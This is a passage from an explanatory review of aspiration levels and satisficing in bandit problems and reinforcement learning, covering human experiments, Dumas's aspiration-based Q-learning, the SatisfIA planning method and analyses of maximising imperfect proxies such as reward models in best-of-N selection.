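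Hudja and Woods then fitted fourteen strategies from earlier research to each student's choices, using a score that penalises strategies with more adjustable settings. Three of them fitted nine students in ten:

- In win-stay lose-shift, the player switches with one fixed probability after a win and another after a loss.
- In reinforcement learning, the player keeps a running value for each arm, updates it after each reward, and tends to choose arms with higher values.
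- In the noisy myopic strategy, the player tends to choose the arm with the highest expected reward in the next round and ignores the value of information.

Win-stay lose-shift fitted the most students, but it doesn't fully describe even those students, because they switched less over time. The students also favoured the box they had just used, even after a loss and after allowing for each box's record. Hudja and Woods therefore designed three new strategies. One is win-stay lose-shift with switching rates that fall over time. The other two are reinforcement learning and the myopic strategy, each with an added bias towards the last box used. The table combines the students from all four versions.

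| Best-fitting strategy | Before adding the new strategies | After adding them |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 109 (51%) | 5 (2%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 66 (31%) | 20 (9%) |
| Noisy myopic | 19 (9%) | 6 (3%) |
| Thompson sampling | 3 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Other earlier strategies | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Win-stay lose-shift with falling rates | – | 10 (5%) |
| Biased reinforcement learning | – | 91 (42%) |
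| Biased myopic | – | 77 (36%) |

In biased reinforcement learning, the player moves the value V of an arm part of the way towards each reward it gives. The probability of staying with the current arm i is

exp(λVᵢ) / [exp(λVᵢ) + Σⱼ exp(λ(Vⱼ + c))], summed over the other arms j

Here λ sets how strongly values affect choices, and c, which is zero or negative, penalises switching. When λ = 10 and there are two arms, the current one with a value of 0.4 and the other with 0.5, the player stays 27% of the time without a penalty and 73% of the time with c = −0.2. The biased myopic strategy uses expected rewards instead of V and adds a bonus for an arm that has just won.

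The two biased strategies still fitted 164 of the 215 students best after Hudja and Woods added learning models from outside the bandit literature. The strategies also fitted 43 of 59 people in a new 2024 experiment with three boxes and 18 draws per problem. The new experiment makes it less likely that the strategies fitted well only because Hudja and Woods had designed them around the first group's data.

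The bias may help, because staying with a box that currently looks worse provides information about it. In simulations of the fitted strategies, reducing either the bias or the randomness lowered average winnings.

The fully optimal strategy was not the best fit for any of the students. This doesn't show that they were satisficers, because none of the fitted strategies includes an aspiration level. The penalty c could account for some satisficing behaviour, since a satisficer would also stay with an arm after accepting it. But a satisficer should become attached to an arm only once it seems good enough, whereas c is the same for good and bad arms.

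### Giving people a goal

A more direct test is to assign people an aspiration level and see how their choices change. In *How Do Performance Goals Influence Exploration-Exploitation Choices?*, Raveendran, Srikanth and colleagues (2023) report that people with challenging goals explored less than people with moderate ones. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, a working paper on the University of Arizona's website, describes the model and four experiments in detail. It appears to be an earlier version of the same research.

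Many theories of organisations predict the opposite result. A high goal is harder to reach, so a manager with one should be dissatisfied more often and search more. The working paper argues that a high goal can also make it easier to learn which options are poor.

Its first example has two arms, one with rewards spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent counts a reward as a success if it exceeds the aspiration level and as a failure otherwise. At a level of 1, the better arm succeeds half the time and the worse arm never does. At a level of 0.75, the success rates are 75% and 25%. Both differences are 50 percentage points, but the agent can recognise an arm that never succeeds more quickly. If it tries each arm twice and then picks the one with more successes, it picks the worse arm 12.5% of the time at a level of 1 and 15.6% of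 the time at 0.75. After six tries of each arm, these figures fall to 0.8% and 3.4%.

The full model has three arms with normally distributed rewards, means of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and a standard deviation of 1. After each play, the agent updates its belief about the arm:

new belief = old belief + 0.5 × (result − old belief), where the result is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure

The simulated agent then plays the arm with the highest belief. In a simulation of 50 rounds with 500,000 agents at each aspiration level, agents with a level of 1.0 played the best arm more often and the worst arm less often than agents with a level of 0.5. In a second simulation, the worst arm became the best after round 30, and the agents with the higher level were slower to find it. The working paper's hypotheses were that people would show the same pattern.

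In the experiments, participants acted as research managers and in each round chose one of three product platforms to invest in. The platforms paid $25, $20 and $15 on average, and each payment could be up to $10 higher or lower. The experimenters told participants that the previous manager had earned an average of either $25 or $20 per round and that they should aim to earn more. Participants were not paid for reaching the goal, but the top five earners received gift certificates.

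The first experiment had 193 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platforms' average payments never changed. The table gives the average number of times each group chose each platform in 50 rounds.

| | Goal of $25 per round | Goal of $20 per round |
|---|---|---|
| $25 platform | 29.1 | 26.3 |
| $20 platform | 13.0 | 13.8 |
| $15 platform | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Total earnings | $1,108.50 | $1,083.10 |

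The differences are statistically significant but small, with the higher goal raising earnings by only about 2%. The group with the $25 goal explored less than the group with the $20 goal, and most of the $20 group's extra exploration went to the $15 platform, which met neither goal. This doesn't fit the idea that people stop searching once an arm meets their goal. If they did, people with a $25 goal would rarely be satisfied and would keep searching, while those with a $20 goal could settle on either of the two better platforms. The goal seems to have affected how people judged each reward more than it affected when they stopped searching.

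In the second experiment, with 200 students at an American university, the averages changed suddenly after round 30, from $25, $20 and $15 to $20, $15 and $25. Participants knew that such changes could happen, but not when. In the last 20 rounds, the group with the higher goal chose the new best platform 5.0 times on average, and the other group chose it 7.5 times. The higher-goal group earned about $10 less after the change but about $18 more before it, so it finished slightly ahead overall.

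A third experiment, with 73 participants, continued for 50 rounds after the change. In the last 20 rounds, the group with the higher goal was again choosing the best platform more often, 13.8 times compared with 10.1 for the other group. In the fourth experiment, with 77 students in Singapore, only the worst platform changed, rising to an average of $30. The higher-goal group chose it 3.3 times in the remaining 20 rounds, compared with 8.1 for the other group.

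### When a harder goal means more switching

Other experiments have found that harder goals increase exploration. *Impact of the Aspiration Level in Exploration Scenarios*, a 2026 conference poster by Danwitz and von Helversen, describes a bandit task with the same points target in every round but arms that varied in how many points they yielded. People switched arms significantly more when low-yielding arms made the target hard to reach, and scored best when the target was of medium difficulty. Participants' self-reported tendency to maximise or satisfice didn't predict how much they switched.

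The two sets of results may be compatible. The higher goal in the investment task equalled the best platform's average, so about half of that platform's payments still counted as successes. If a goal is so high that almost every reward from every arm fails, the agents in the working paper's model learn nothing about which arm is better and choose among them nearly at random. According to the working paper, its findings may not hold for goals beyond what any option offers. The poster does not make clear whether the goal in the hard condition of Danwitz and von Helversen's task was that high.

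Changing the arms can affect how much people explore as well as how hard the goal is to reach, even when the stated target stays the same. In another bandit experiment, Danwitz, Hosch and von Helversen varied whether people could only win, only lose, or do either, and found that people explored less when they could only win.

Comparing themselves with others can also lead people to explore more. Lauenstein, Newark and Baumann (2025), in *How Mixed Performance Feedback Shapes Exploration*, found that people who learned of a high-performing peer explored more than those who learned of a low-performing one. The effect was weaker in people who strongly tended to see themselves favourably. As participants improved, their results against a strong peer became mixed, so they could decide that they were doing well enough.

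### Maximising with a limited memory

A person with limited memory may also use an aspiration level because it is a practical way to seek the most reward. In *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* (2020), Liu and Halpern model such a person as a probabilistic finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them partly at random.

They prove that no such machine can match the best arm's average reward in the long run on every ordering of a typical bandit's arms. If the machine can commit to one arm for good, it has some chance of choosing the wrong one. If it never commits, it keeps playing inferior arms at some minimum rate, because with a finite number of states, that rate can't shrink to zero. Thompson sampling avoids this only by keeping counts of wins and losses that can grow without limit.

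Liu and Halpern's machine compares each real arm with an imaginary one that wins at the aspiration level:

1. It starts with a level of almost 100% and the first arm.
2. After each play, it simulates a win or loss for the imaginary arm. A counter goes up by one if only the real arm won and down by one if only the imaginary arm won.
3. If the counter reaches +20, the machine keeps the real arm for good. If it reaches −3, the machine moves to the next arm and resets the counter.
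4. If every arm has failed, it lowers the level by one percentage point and starts again.

The machine is slower to accept an arm than to reject one, because acceptance is permanent but it can return to a rejected arm later. Liu and Halpern compare this asymmetry to people's tendency to give bad results more weight than good ones, and the high starting level to optimism. A lucky run can make the machine keep a poor arm permanently, much as some gamblers stay with a "lucky" slot machine.

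In simulations with 50 arms, the machine needed 115,000 states, which take 17 bits to store. After 50,000 rounds, the arm it chose had a chance of winning that was on average 0.008 below the best arm's, compared with 0.003 for Thompson sampling and 0.025 for epsilon-greedy.

However, a limited memory doesn't by itself explain why anyone would use an aspiration level. Liu and Halpern also tested a machine that compares two real arms at a time and discards the worse one. It needed slightly fewer states and came slightly closer to the best arm, with a difference of 0.007. They consider it less like human behaviour because it alternates between arms at every step, which would be impractical for a gambler if the arms were at opposite ends of a large room.

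They also offer no data on human choices, and their settings wouldn't suit the short problems that Hudja and Woods used. With three arms that win 30%, 60% and 80% of the time, the machine would take about 27 rounds to reject all three and lower its level for the first time, and most of the students' problems would have ended by then.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose someone facing those three arms wins six times in ten plays of the 60% arm and then stays with it. They may have a threshold of 50%, or they may be too impatient to explore the other arms. They may have forgotten how the other arms performed, or believe that better arms are rare. All four explanations predict the same choices, so more data from the same task may not distinguish them.

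An experimenter can separate them by keeping the arms the same and changing one other thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected effect if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The goal people receive | They accept different arms |
| Impatience | The delay before they receive their winnings | They explore less when the delay is longer |
| Limited memory | Whether the screen shows past results | They return to neglected arms more sensibly when it does |
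| Prior belief | What people know about how common good arms are | They search longer when good arms are common |

Hudja and Woods controlled for two of these factors by showing everyone the past results and telling them how the boxes were filled. The bias towards the last box therefore can't be due only to forgetting results or not knowing how common good boxes were. Their comparison of fixed and random endings doesn't test impatience, because the expected number of draws was the same in both.

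The investment experiments changed the goal while keeping the arms the same, which is the right way to test for a threshold. But the instructions also gave the two groups different information. A participant who learns that the previous manager averaged $25 has reason to think that some platform pays about that much. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible could therefore reject the $20 platform sooner, without having any threshold. The other group learned only that an average of $20 was possible, so the two groups may have differed in their beliefs as well as their goals.

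An experimenter could avoid this by giving everyone the same information about past earnings and openly drawing each person's goal at random, so that no one could learn anything about the arms from their goal. Paying a bonus for reaching the goal would create a new problem, because even someone who only wanted to earn the most money would then have a reason to aim for the goal.

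## Rules that aim at an exact return, in bandits and gridworlds

An agent with a target-matching rule aims to earn a set amount on average, so it can earn too much, unlike participants in the investment experiments, who only had to beat a figure. If the agent knows the arms' means, it can easily hit its target by mixing two arms in the right proportions. In 2023 Clément Dumas tried to build agents that learn to hit such a target, in bandits and in tasks with several steps, during a two-month internship under the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

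It was a small student project. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), its web page, describes a final-year bachelor's internship that produced a forum post, a report and the code. Neither the post nor the report was peer reviewed, and it was Dumas's first project in reinforcement learning. The fullest account is the report, *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023), which calls the agents "ℵ-satisficers". The post changed the term to "ℵ-aspiring".

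### Q-learning with a different goal

A bandit offers the same arms in every round. In a Markov decision process, the agent's action also affects which situation, or state, it faces next, so a good choice now can depend on what becomes possible later. The return is the total reward over an episode. A discount factor γ below 1 can make later rewards count for less by multiplying them once for each step of delay.

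Q-learning is a standard method for learning to maximise the return. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This number estimates the return from taking that action and continuing as planned. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new state s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

r + γ · (highest Q in state s′)

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the best action has a value of 4. With γ = 1, the agent moves its estimate of the first action's value towards 5. Moving an estimate of 3 a tenth of the way gives 3.2. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, so the agent can handle tasks with too many states to list.

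Dumas kept this method but replaced the highest value with an intermediate one. In each state, the agent aims for a value ℵ that lies a fraction λ of the way from the lowest Q to the highest. If no action has exactly this value, it mixes the nearest ones on either side, playing the upper one with probability

p = (ℵ − lower action's Q) / (upper action's Q − lower action's Q)

With the three arms and λ = 0.8, the agent aims for 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 and plays the 0.6 and 0.8 arms equally often. It uses ℵ instead of the highest Q when it updates its estimates. With λ = 1, the method is ordinary Q-learning. According to Dumas, another intern proved that the estimates converge for every value of λ, as they do in ordinary Q-learning.

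Dumas explains that an earlier "satisficing" form of Q-learning, by Goodrich and Quigley (2004), has no aspiration level and that its agent considers an action only if the estimated gain exceeds the estimated cost.

### What λ says about the return

In a bandit with a fixed number of rounds, the return rises linearly with λ. The value of the remaining rounds doesn't depend on which arm the agent plays, so it adds the same amount to every arm's Q. With the three arms, the expected total over ten rounds is therefore 3 + 5λ.

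This can fail when actions affect the next state. Dumas gives an example with two successive choices. In the first state, one action leads to a second state and the other gives a return of zero. In the second state, the agent can get either 20 or nothing, so it aims for 20λ. Moving to the second state is therefore worth only 20λ, and in the first state the agent aims for a fraction λ of that, which makes its expected return 20λ². With λ = 0.5 this is 5, but the midpoint between the worst and best possible returns is 10.

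The gap arises because the agent has to make the rewarding choice twice, each time with probability λ. To get 10 on average, it needs λ ≈ 0.71. If there were five such choices in a row, λ = 0.5 would yield about 0.6, and the agent would need λ ≈ 0.87 for a return of 10. A designer could find the right λ by trying many values, but it would not carry over to another task. Setting λ < 1 guarantees only that the agent does not fully maximise, and it may come very close.

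A fixed λ also makes behaviour more random than it has to be, as *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* points out. Suppose an agent can take 0 or 2 in each of two steps and aims for a total of 2. It could get exactly 2 every time by taking 2 and then 0. With the same λ in both steps, it has to choose between 0 and 2 with equal probability each time, and half the time it ends up with a total of 0 or 4.

### Two ways to carry a target forward

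Dumas therefore gave the agent a target for the whole episode and let the fraction λ vary from step to step. After each step, the agent needs a new target for the rest of the episode. This new target has to meet two conditions:

- It must be consistent, which means that the reward just received plus the new target (discounted by γ) must equal the old target on average.
- It must be feasible, which means that it must lie between the lowest and highest Q in the new state.

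If both conditions hold at every step, the expected return equals the original target.

The obvious method is to subtract what the agent has already received, which Dumas calls a hard update:

new target = (old target − reward) / γ

Under a hard update, an agent that wants 10 apples and has picked 3 now wants 7. This kind of update can produce a target that the agent cannot meet. In Dumas's example, γ = 1, the target is 10, and the first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state the agent has received 15, so its new target is −5, but it cannot reduce its total and finishes with 15. In the other it has received 1, so its new target is 9, and an action with a reward of exactly 9 brings the total to 10. The average total is therefore 12.5, which is above the target of 10.

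The agent would have to average only 5 when it reaches the second state to bring the overall average down to 10. A hard update cannot lead the agent to do this, because the update uses only the rewards in the current episode, not what would have happened in the other state.

Dumas's alternative, aspiration rescaling, does take account of both. For each action the agent learns two further values. Q_high is the expected return if the agent takes the action, then the maximising action in the next state, and then returns to its usual policy. Q_low is the same with the minimising action. After choosing an action, the agent calculates where that action's ordinary value lies between these two:

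next λ = (Q − Q_low) / (Q_high − Q_low)

When the agent sees which state it has reached, it sets its new target that same fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest Q in that state, which guarantees that the target is feasible.

Suppose in the second state of the example, the agent can also choose an action that gives no reward. The first action's Q_low is then the average of 15 and 1, which is 8, and its Q_high is the average of 15 and 10, which is 12.5. For the action to return 10 on average, λ has to be 2/4.5, or about 0.44. The target in the second state is therefore 9λ = 4. An agent that reaches that state finishes with a total of 5 on average, so the overall average is that of 15 and 5, which is 10.

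The proof that this works in general depends on when the agent calculates λ. It does so before it knows which state comes next, so λ is the same number for every possible next state. Leaving discounting aside, the expected reward plus the expected new target is then

Q_low + λ · (Q_high − Q_low)

which equals Q by the definition of λ. Since the agent chose its mix of actions so that their Q values average to the old target, the average stays correct from one step to the next.

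The example also shows that a correct average can come with fewer exact hits. With hard updates, the agent gets exactly 10 in half of the episodes, but with rescaling it does so in only about 22%. In another 28% it finishes with just 1, to make up for the half that end with 15. In a comment under *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, Heitzig argues that an agent with many tasks can still expect to meet its goals on average, provided that luck in one task is largely independent of luck in the next. This is reasonable for a household that buys apples every week, but less so for a task that happens only once.

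### What happened in the experiments

Dumas tested deep-learning versions of these rules in three environments, and rescaled the rewards so that the best possible return was 1.

| Environment | What the agent does | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated bandit | Chooses among the same arms for a fixed number of rounds | Each arm's fixed payment plus random noise |
| Boat race | Moves around a small grid with arrows on some squares | 3 for entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction, −1 for any other move |
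| Empty grid | Turns and moves through an empty room to a goal square | 1 − 0.9 × (share of allowed steps used) on reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |

For most results, Dumas averaged ten training runs and tested each trained agent 100 times to see how close the agents came to their targets. Unlike the bandit simulations that measure regret, his tests did not count what the agents gained or lost while learning.

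The agents with a fixed λ behaved as the theory predicts. Their return rose linearly with λ in the bandit. In the boat race and the empty grid the relation looked quadratic, though the empty grid results were very noisy. The return in the empty grid also dropped at λ = 1, where the method is an ordinary DQN, so the maximising method was itself unstable there. Dumas had no time to tune its settings. Poor results in the empty grid are therefore weak evidence against target-matching in particular.

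Aspiration rescaling has better theoretical support than hard updates but performed worse. Early in training, the agent's value estimates were wrong, so it rescaled its targets incorrectly and learned poor strategies. It kept using them because it explored less as training went on.

The trouble appeared even in the bandit, where λ alone had worked well. The agent's estimates started too low, so it treated returns as out of reach when they were not. Dumas tried to correct this by carrying over any part of the target that the chosen action did not seem to cover:

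new target = (old target − Q of the chosen action) / γ + rescaled target

But this made the agent overshoot its target by a wide margin early in training. All the estimates were small at first, so the uncovered part was large, and the agent began each episode by choosing the arms with the highest rewards, whatever its target was. Later in training it started to avoid reward towards the end of each episode, and the average return came down to about the target.

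The final average was therefore roughly right, but the agent reached it by maximising for part of the episode and avoiding reward for the rest. An agent can earn the same expected return in different ways. For example, an agent with the three arms could toss a weighted coin once, then play the 0.8 arm throughout with probability 40% and the 0.3 arm throughout otherwise. Its total over 1,000 rounds would average the required 500 across runs, but each run would end near 800 or near 300.

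To compare the two updates more systematically, Dumas added a setting, ρ, that blends them. At ρ = 0 the agent uses hard updates, and at ρ = 1 its update is equivalent on average to rescaling. Another setting, μ, smoothed the changes in λ during learning to stop the agent from switching between extremes. For each combination of ρ and μ, he trained agents with ten different targets and measured how far their average returns were from those targets. Results were good only when ρ was small, and they showed no clear pattern across values of μ.

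### Why accuracy matters more than ranking

Dumas attributes these difficulties to a difference in what the agents have to learn. A maximising agent only needs to know which action is best, so its estimates can be far too low or too high as long as the best action has the highest estimate. An agent that aims at an exact return needs accurate estimates of the values themselves.

Suppose an agent ranks the three arms correctly but estimates their means at 0.15, 0.3 and 0.4, half of the true values. It plays ten rounds without improving its estimates. If it is a target-matching agent, it aims for a total of 5.

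| Rule | Aim | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | As much as possible | 8 |
| Target-matching with hard updates | 5 | about 5.5 |
| Target-matching with rescaling | 5 | 8 |

The maximising agent loses nothing through its error. With hard updates, the agent at first estimates that even the best arm yields too little to reach 5, so it plays the 0.8 arm for three rounds. By then it has about 2.4 and needs only 2.6 more, which it estimates is feasible. If it spreads the rest evenly over the remaining rounds, it keeps receiving about twice what it expects, moves to poorer arms, and spends the last three rounds on the 0.3 arm. With rescaling, the agent also starts at the top of the range it estimates is possible, but its calculation doesn't use the rewards it receives, so it stays there to the end.

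With hard updates, an agent that is ahead of its target aims for less return afterwards, and one that is behind aims for more, so errors in the estimates partly cancel out. According to *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, the method needs either exact values or the ability to recover from overshooting.

A bandit always allows some recovery while rounds remain, because the poor arms stay available. The boat race also allows it, because the agent can lose reward by moving the wrong way. The empty grid doesn't, because the only reward comes at the end, when the agent can no longer adjust. The good results for hard updates may therefore be partly due to the choice of test environments. In Dumas's example with an early reward of 15, hard updates fail even though the agent knows all the values.

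Accurate values also take longer to learn than a ranking. If an arm's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 plays is typically off by about 0.05, and halving that error takes four times as many plays. A hundred plays are enough to tell the 0.6 arm from the 0.8 arm, but an agent without feedback that relied on such averages would often miss a target of 0.5 by several hundredths in every round.

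With rescaling, the agent must also learn three sets of values at once. Each set depends on the agent's policy, and the policy depends on them, so an error in one set can spread to the others. A maximising DQN's values and policy also depend on each other, but it learns only one set of values.

### Learning the limits first

At the end of the internship, Dumas tried a version that removes part of this circularity. The proof of consistency holds for any lower and upper values, provided that the action's own value stays between them, so they need not come from minimising and maximising in the next step. An agent can therefore learn the lower and upper values separately, each with its own fixed λ, before it receives a target.

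The value of an action is then the target if the target lies between that action's limits, and otherwise the nearer limit. With the three arms, lower and upper fractions of 0.2 and 0.8 give limits of 4 and 7 over ten rounds. An agent with a target of 5 aims for 5, while one with a target of 8 aims for 7.

Dumas lists several advantages. A user can change the target without retraining the agent, the two limits can come from any suitable learning method, and training them independently should be more stable. The agent also has more freedom in choosing its mix of actions, so a designer could add safety rules to that choice.

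In the bandit and the boat race, the two limiting agents had settled on their final behaviour after 100,000 training steps, but their value estimates were still too low. After a million steps, hard updates worked no better than before, but rescaling had improved enough to match this simpler method. This is the best evidence for Dumas's diagnosis, because the behaviour stayed the same while the estimates had time to improve. It also suggests that rescaling can work in these simple environments with much longer training.

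In the empty grid, the new version did poorly. Dumas suggests that the lower agent mostly learned to stay in the top-left corner while the upper agent learned to walk to the goal, so each had little experience of the states the other visited. An agent that mixes the two would then rely on bad estimates over much of the grid. He did not test this explanation, but proposes training both sets of values further on the states the combined agent reaches.

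### Planning for several quantities at once

The work continued in SatisfIA, a larger project that Heitzig leads from Potsdam with about fifteen part-time volunteers. Its central idea is that a goal should name acceptable ranges for things people can observe, rather than a quantity to increase. In the project's example, an AI system that manages the climate would keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of maximising some function of temperature and GDP. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the project's posts, which start with a basic algorithm and then cover goals expressed as intervals.

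The most developed result is in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), by Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver. They replace the single reward with several measured quantities, and the single target with a set of acceptable combinations. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent meets this goal if the expected numbers of apples and oranges and the expected cost form a combination in the set.

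The agent plans instead of learning. It starts with a correct model of the task, including the probability of every outcome of every action. The task must be finite and never return to an earlier state. A bandit with known means and a fixed number of rounds meets these conditions if the state includes the round number.

When there is only one quantity, the method is close to Dumas's last version. The agent first computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state by minimising or maximising until the end. These limits don't depend on the target, so the calculation isn't circular. The target can be an interval, and after each step the agent moves it to the corresponding place between the new limits, shrinking it if it doesn't fit.

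Suppose an agent plays the three arms for ten rounds and aims for an expected total between 4.5 and 5.5. Its limits at the start are 3 and 8. If it plays the 0.8 arm first, the limits for the nine remaining rounds are 2.7 and 7.2, and its new target runs from 3.7 to 4.7. It could also have started with either of the other arms, since each leaves the target within reach.

In each round, the agent first picks an action by whatever criterion its designer likes. If that action alone would take the expected total outside the target, the agent randomises between it and another action that shifts the expected total back toward the target, keeping the first as likely as possible. In the last round, an agent that needs an expected reward of exactly 0.5 and has picked the 0.8 arm can play it with probability of only 40%, and must otherwise play the 0.3 arm. A wider target lets the agent play its first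 choice more often. If any expected reward from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, it can play the 0.8 arm with probability 60%.

Two limits are not enough to describe the possible expected totals of several quantities. For two quantities, such as apples and cost, these totals form a region in a plane, which may have a complicated shape. Dima and colleagues replace this region with a triangle whose corners are the expected totals of three fixed reference policies. For d quantities, they need d + 1 policies. Each state has its own triangle, and the agent carries its target from one triangle to the next by matching their corners, just as Dumas uses λ to carry a position from one interval to the next. To choose an action, the agent picks one candidate freely and one more for each corner, then finds the mix that meets the target and gives the free candidate the highest possible probability.

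This method provably always meets the target if the target overlaps the starting triangle, and suitable reference policies provably exist for any feasible target. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state, and the time per step grows as a power of the number of quantities, d. No upper limit has been proved for the time it takes to find the reference policies. In simulations on random tree-shaped tasks, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to d. A simplified calculation, which assumes that the policies' results lie in random directions around the target, gives an average of 2d + 1 attempts, or five for two quantities.

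The method also covers some goals stated as probabilities. If each quantity is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected total is the event's probability. A user could then ask for at least a 95% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of an accident.

A satisficing goal is another special case, in which the upper end of the interval is the highest total the agent could expect. Such an agent starts out willing to maximise. But the interval cannot grow from one step to the next, so if the agent reaches a state with a wider range of possible totals, the upper end of its target may lie below the new maximum. From then on, full maximising is no longer acceptable, whereas it always remains acceptable under an ordinary threshold rule.

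Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for the free choice. The agent could prefer actions that keep the total fairly stable, or that resemble what people usually do in the same task. It could also avoid states from which it could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against strictly minimising any such measure, since that would bring back the extreme behaviour they want to avoid. Instead, they propose a random choice weighted towards actions that score well. The proofs do not address whether an agent that chooses this way is safer when its measurements are faulty.

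The guarantee depends on the agent knowing the model. Dumas's agents failed because their values were inaccurate, whereas a planner with a correct model can calculate exact values. In a bandit, the agent doesn't know the arms' means, so the theorem covers only the part of the problem that was already easy with three arms and a known target. An agent with a slightly wrong model would miss its target, and the theorem doesn't limit by how much.

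Dima and colleagues say that an agent could also learn the reference policies by trial and error. This should be easier than what Dumas attempted, because with one quantity the agent only has to learn how to maximise and minimise it, and both are standard problems. The agent would still need accurate values for the two policies, not just the right actions. Dima and colleagues describe early experiments with a single quantity as promising but give no figures, and they still call these results preliminary in a slightly corrected version of the paper from February 2025.

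## When the reward is an imperfect measure of what is wanted

In all the comparisons so far, the reward was exactly what the agent's user wanted. Often the reward is only a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the user wants, such as clicks for reader satisfaction. An option can then score highly because it is good or because the measurement errs in its favour, and an agent that seeks the highest score selects for both. The safety argument for aspirations is that maximising a proxy may mainly select for its errors.

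Heitzig, in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (last updated in 2024), explains the reasoning behind the SatisfIA project. A powerful AI agent that optimises an objective could cause a disaster unless the objective matches human welfare almost perfectly. He thinks nobody can write down such an objective, because welfare theorists still disagree after centuries of trying to define welfare. It is also unclear whether anyone can stop AI systems from becoming powerful. He concludes that powerful agents shouldn't optimise any objective. He considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a powerful agent with bad goals can do great harm without optimising.

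Heitzig adds that a non-maximising agent need not be weak, because the policy that is best by the true standard usually doesn't maximise the proxy. Even if that is right, the agent can't tell which policy is truly best, so the one with the highest proxy value may still be its best guess.

### Two bandits with faulty measurements

Suppose the true values of 100 arms are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows every arm's proxy value, so it doesn't need to explore. The maximising rule takes the arm with the highest proxy. The satisficing rule picks at random among the arms with a proxy above a threshold of 1.

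In the first bandit, each arm's proxy is its true value plus an independent error, which is also standard normal. Half the variance in the proxies is error, so an arm's expected true value is half its proxy. The highest of the 100 proxies averages about 3.55, so the maximising agent's arm has an expected true value of about 1.77. The satisficing agent accepts proxies above 1, which average 1.83, so its arm has an expected true value of about 0.92. Choosing the highest proxy favours arms with large positive errors, and the maximising agent's arm is on average 1.77 worse than its proxy, but no other arm has a higher expected true value.

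In the second bandit, every proxy is exact except for one random arm's, which is 10 too high. The maximising agent almost always takes this arm, so the expected true value of its choice is 0, the same as from choosing at random. About 16 of the other arms have proxies above 1, and their true values average 1.53. The satisficing agent picks the faulty arm about 6% of the time, so the expected true value of its choice is about 1.43.

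The threshold matters as well as the kind of error.

| Rule | Expected true value, errors in every arm | Expected true value, one arm inflated by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any arm at random | 0 | 0 |
| Random arm with proxy above 0 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Random arm with proxy above 1 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Random arm with proxy above 2 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| Random arm with proxy above 3 | 1.75, if any arm passes | 0.21 |
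| Arm with the highest proxy | 1.77 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, the faulty arm in the second bandit is usually the only one that passes, so the satisficing agent does little better than the maximiser.

The correlation between the proxy and the true value is about 0.71 in both of these bandits, so a user who checked only that correlation could not tell them apart. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case in which a language model has three possible outputs. The proxy correlates positively with true quality, but the output with the highest proxy value is a poor one that the model produces only 2% of the time.

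Which agent does better also depends on how the proxy is wrong, not just on how many arms are faulty. Suppose one arm in 100 is still faulty, but its proxy is an unrelated draw from the same standard normal distribution instead of being 10 too high. The proxy for that arm then has only a 1% chance of being the highest. Maximising is now clearly better, with the maximising agent getting about 2.48 on average and the satisficing agent about 1.51.

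Choosing at random among acceptable arms provides the protection in the second bandit, but most satisficing rules with proved regret bounds don't choose that way. Simple-Sat and SELECT both favour arms with high averages, so Simple-Sat would choose the faulty arm every time and SELECT would usually end up choosing it too.

### Errors with heavy tails

Large errors are harmless if large true values are much more common, so the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The normal distribution has light tails, but in a heavy-tailed distribution the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

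Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse an agent that picks at random among options whose proxy value is above a threshold, which they note could model satisficing. They assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true value. As the threshold rises, the agent's expected true value falls back to the average over all options if the error has heavy tails and the true value has sufficiently lighter ones. It grows without limit if the error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit. Satisficing at a very high threshold therefore fails under the same kind of error as maximising. Kwa and colleagues say that real errors seem to violate the independence assumption.

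Best-of-N selection in language models is a direct counterpart to the maximising rule with known proxies. A model writes N answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how the true quality of the selected answer changes as N grows, provided that true quality has an upper and a lower limit.

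| Error in the score | Quality of the selected answer as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with exponential tails | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed | Ends at the average of a random answer |
| Normal, but with a larger spread for worse answers | Can end below the average of a random answer |

The result in the last row can occur without heavy-tailed errors. Suppose 50 arms have a true value of +1 and proxy errors with a standard deviation of 1, and another 50 have a true value of −1 and proxy errors with a standard deviation of 3. The arm with the highest proxy is a bad one about 97% of the time, so the maximising agent's choice has an expected true value of about −0.95. An arm chosen at random from those with a proxy above 1 has an expected true value of about +0.33.

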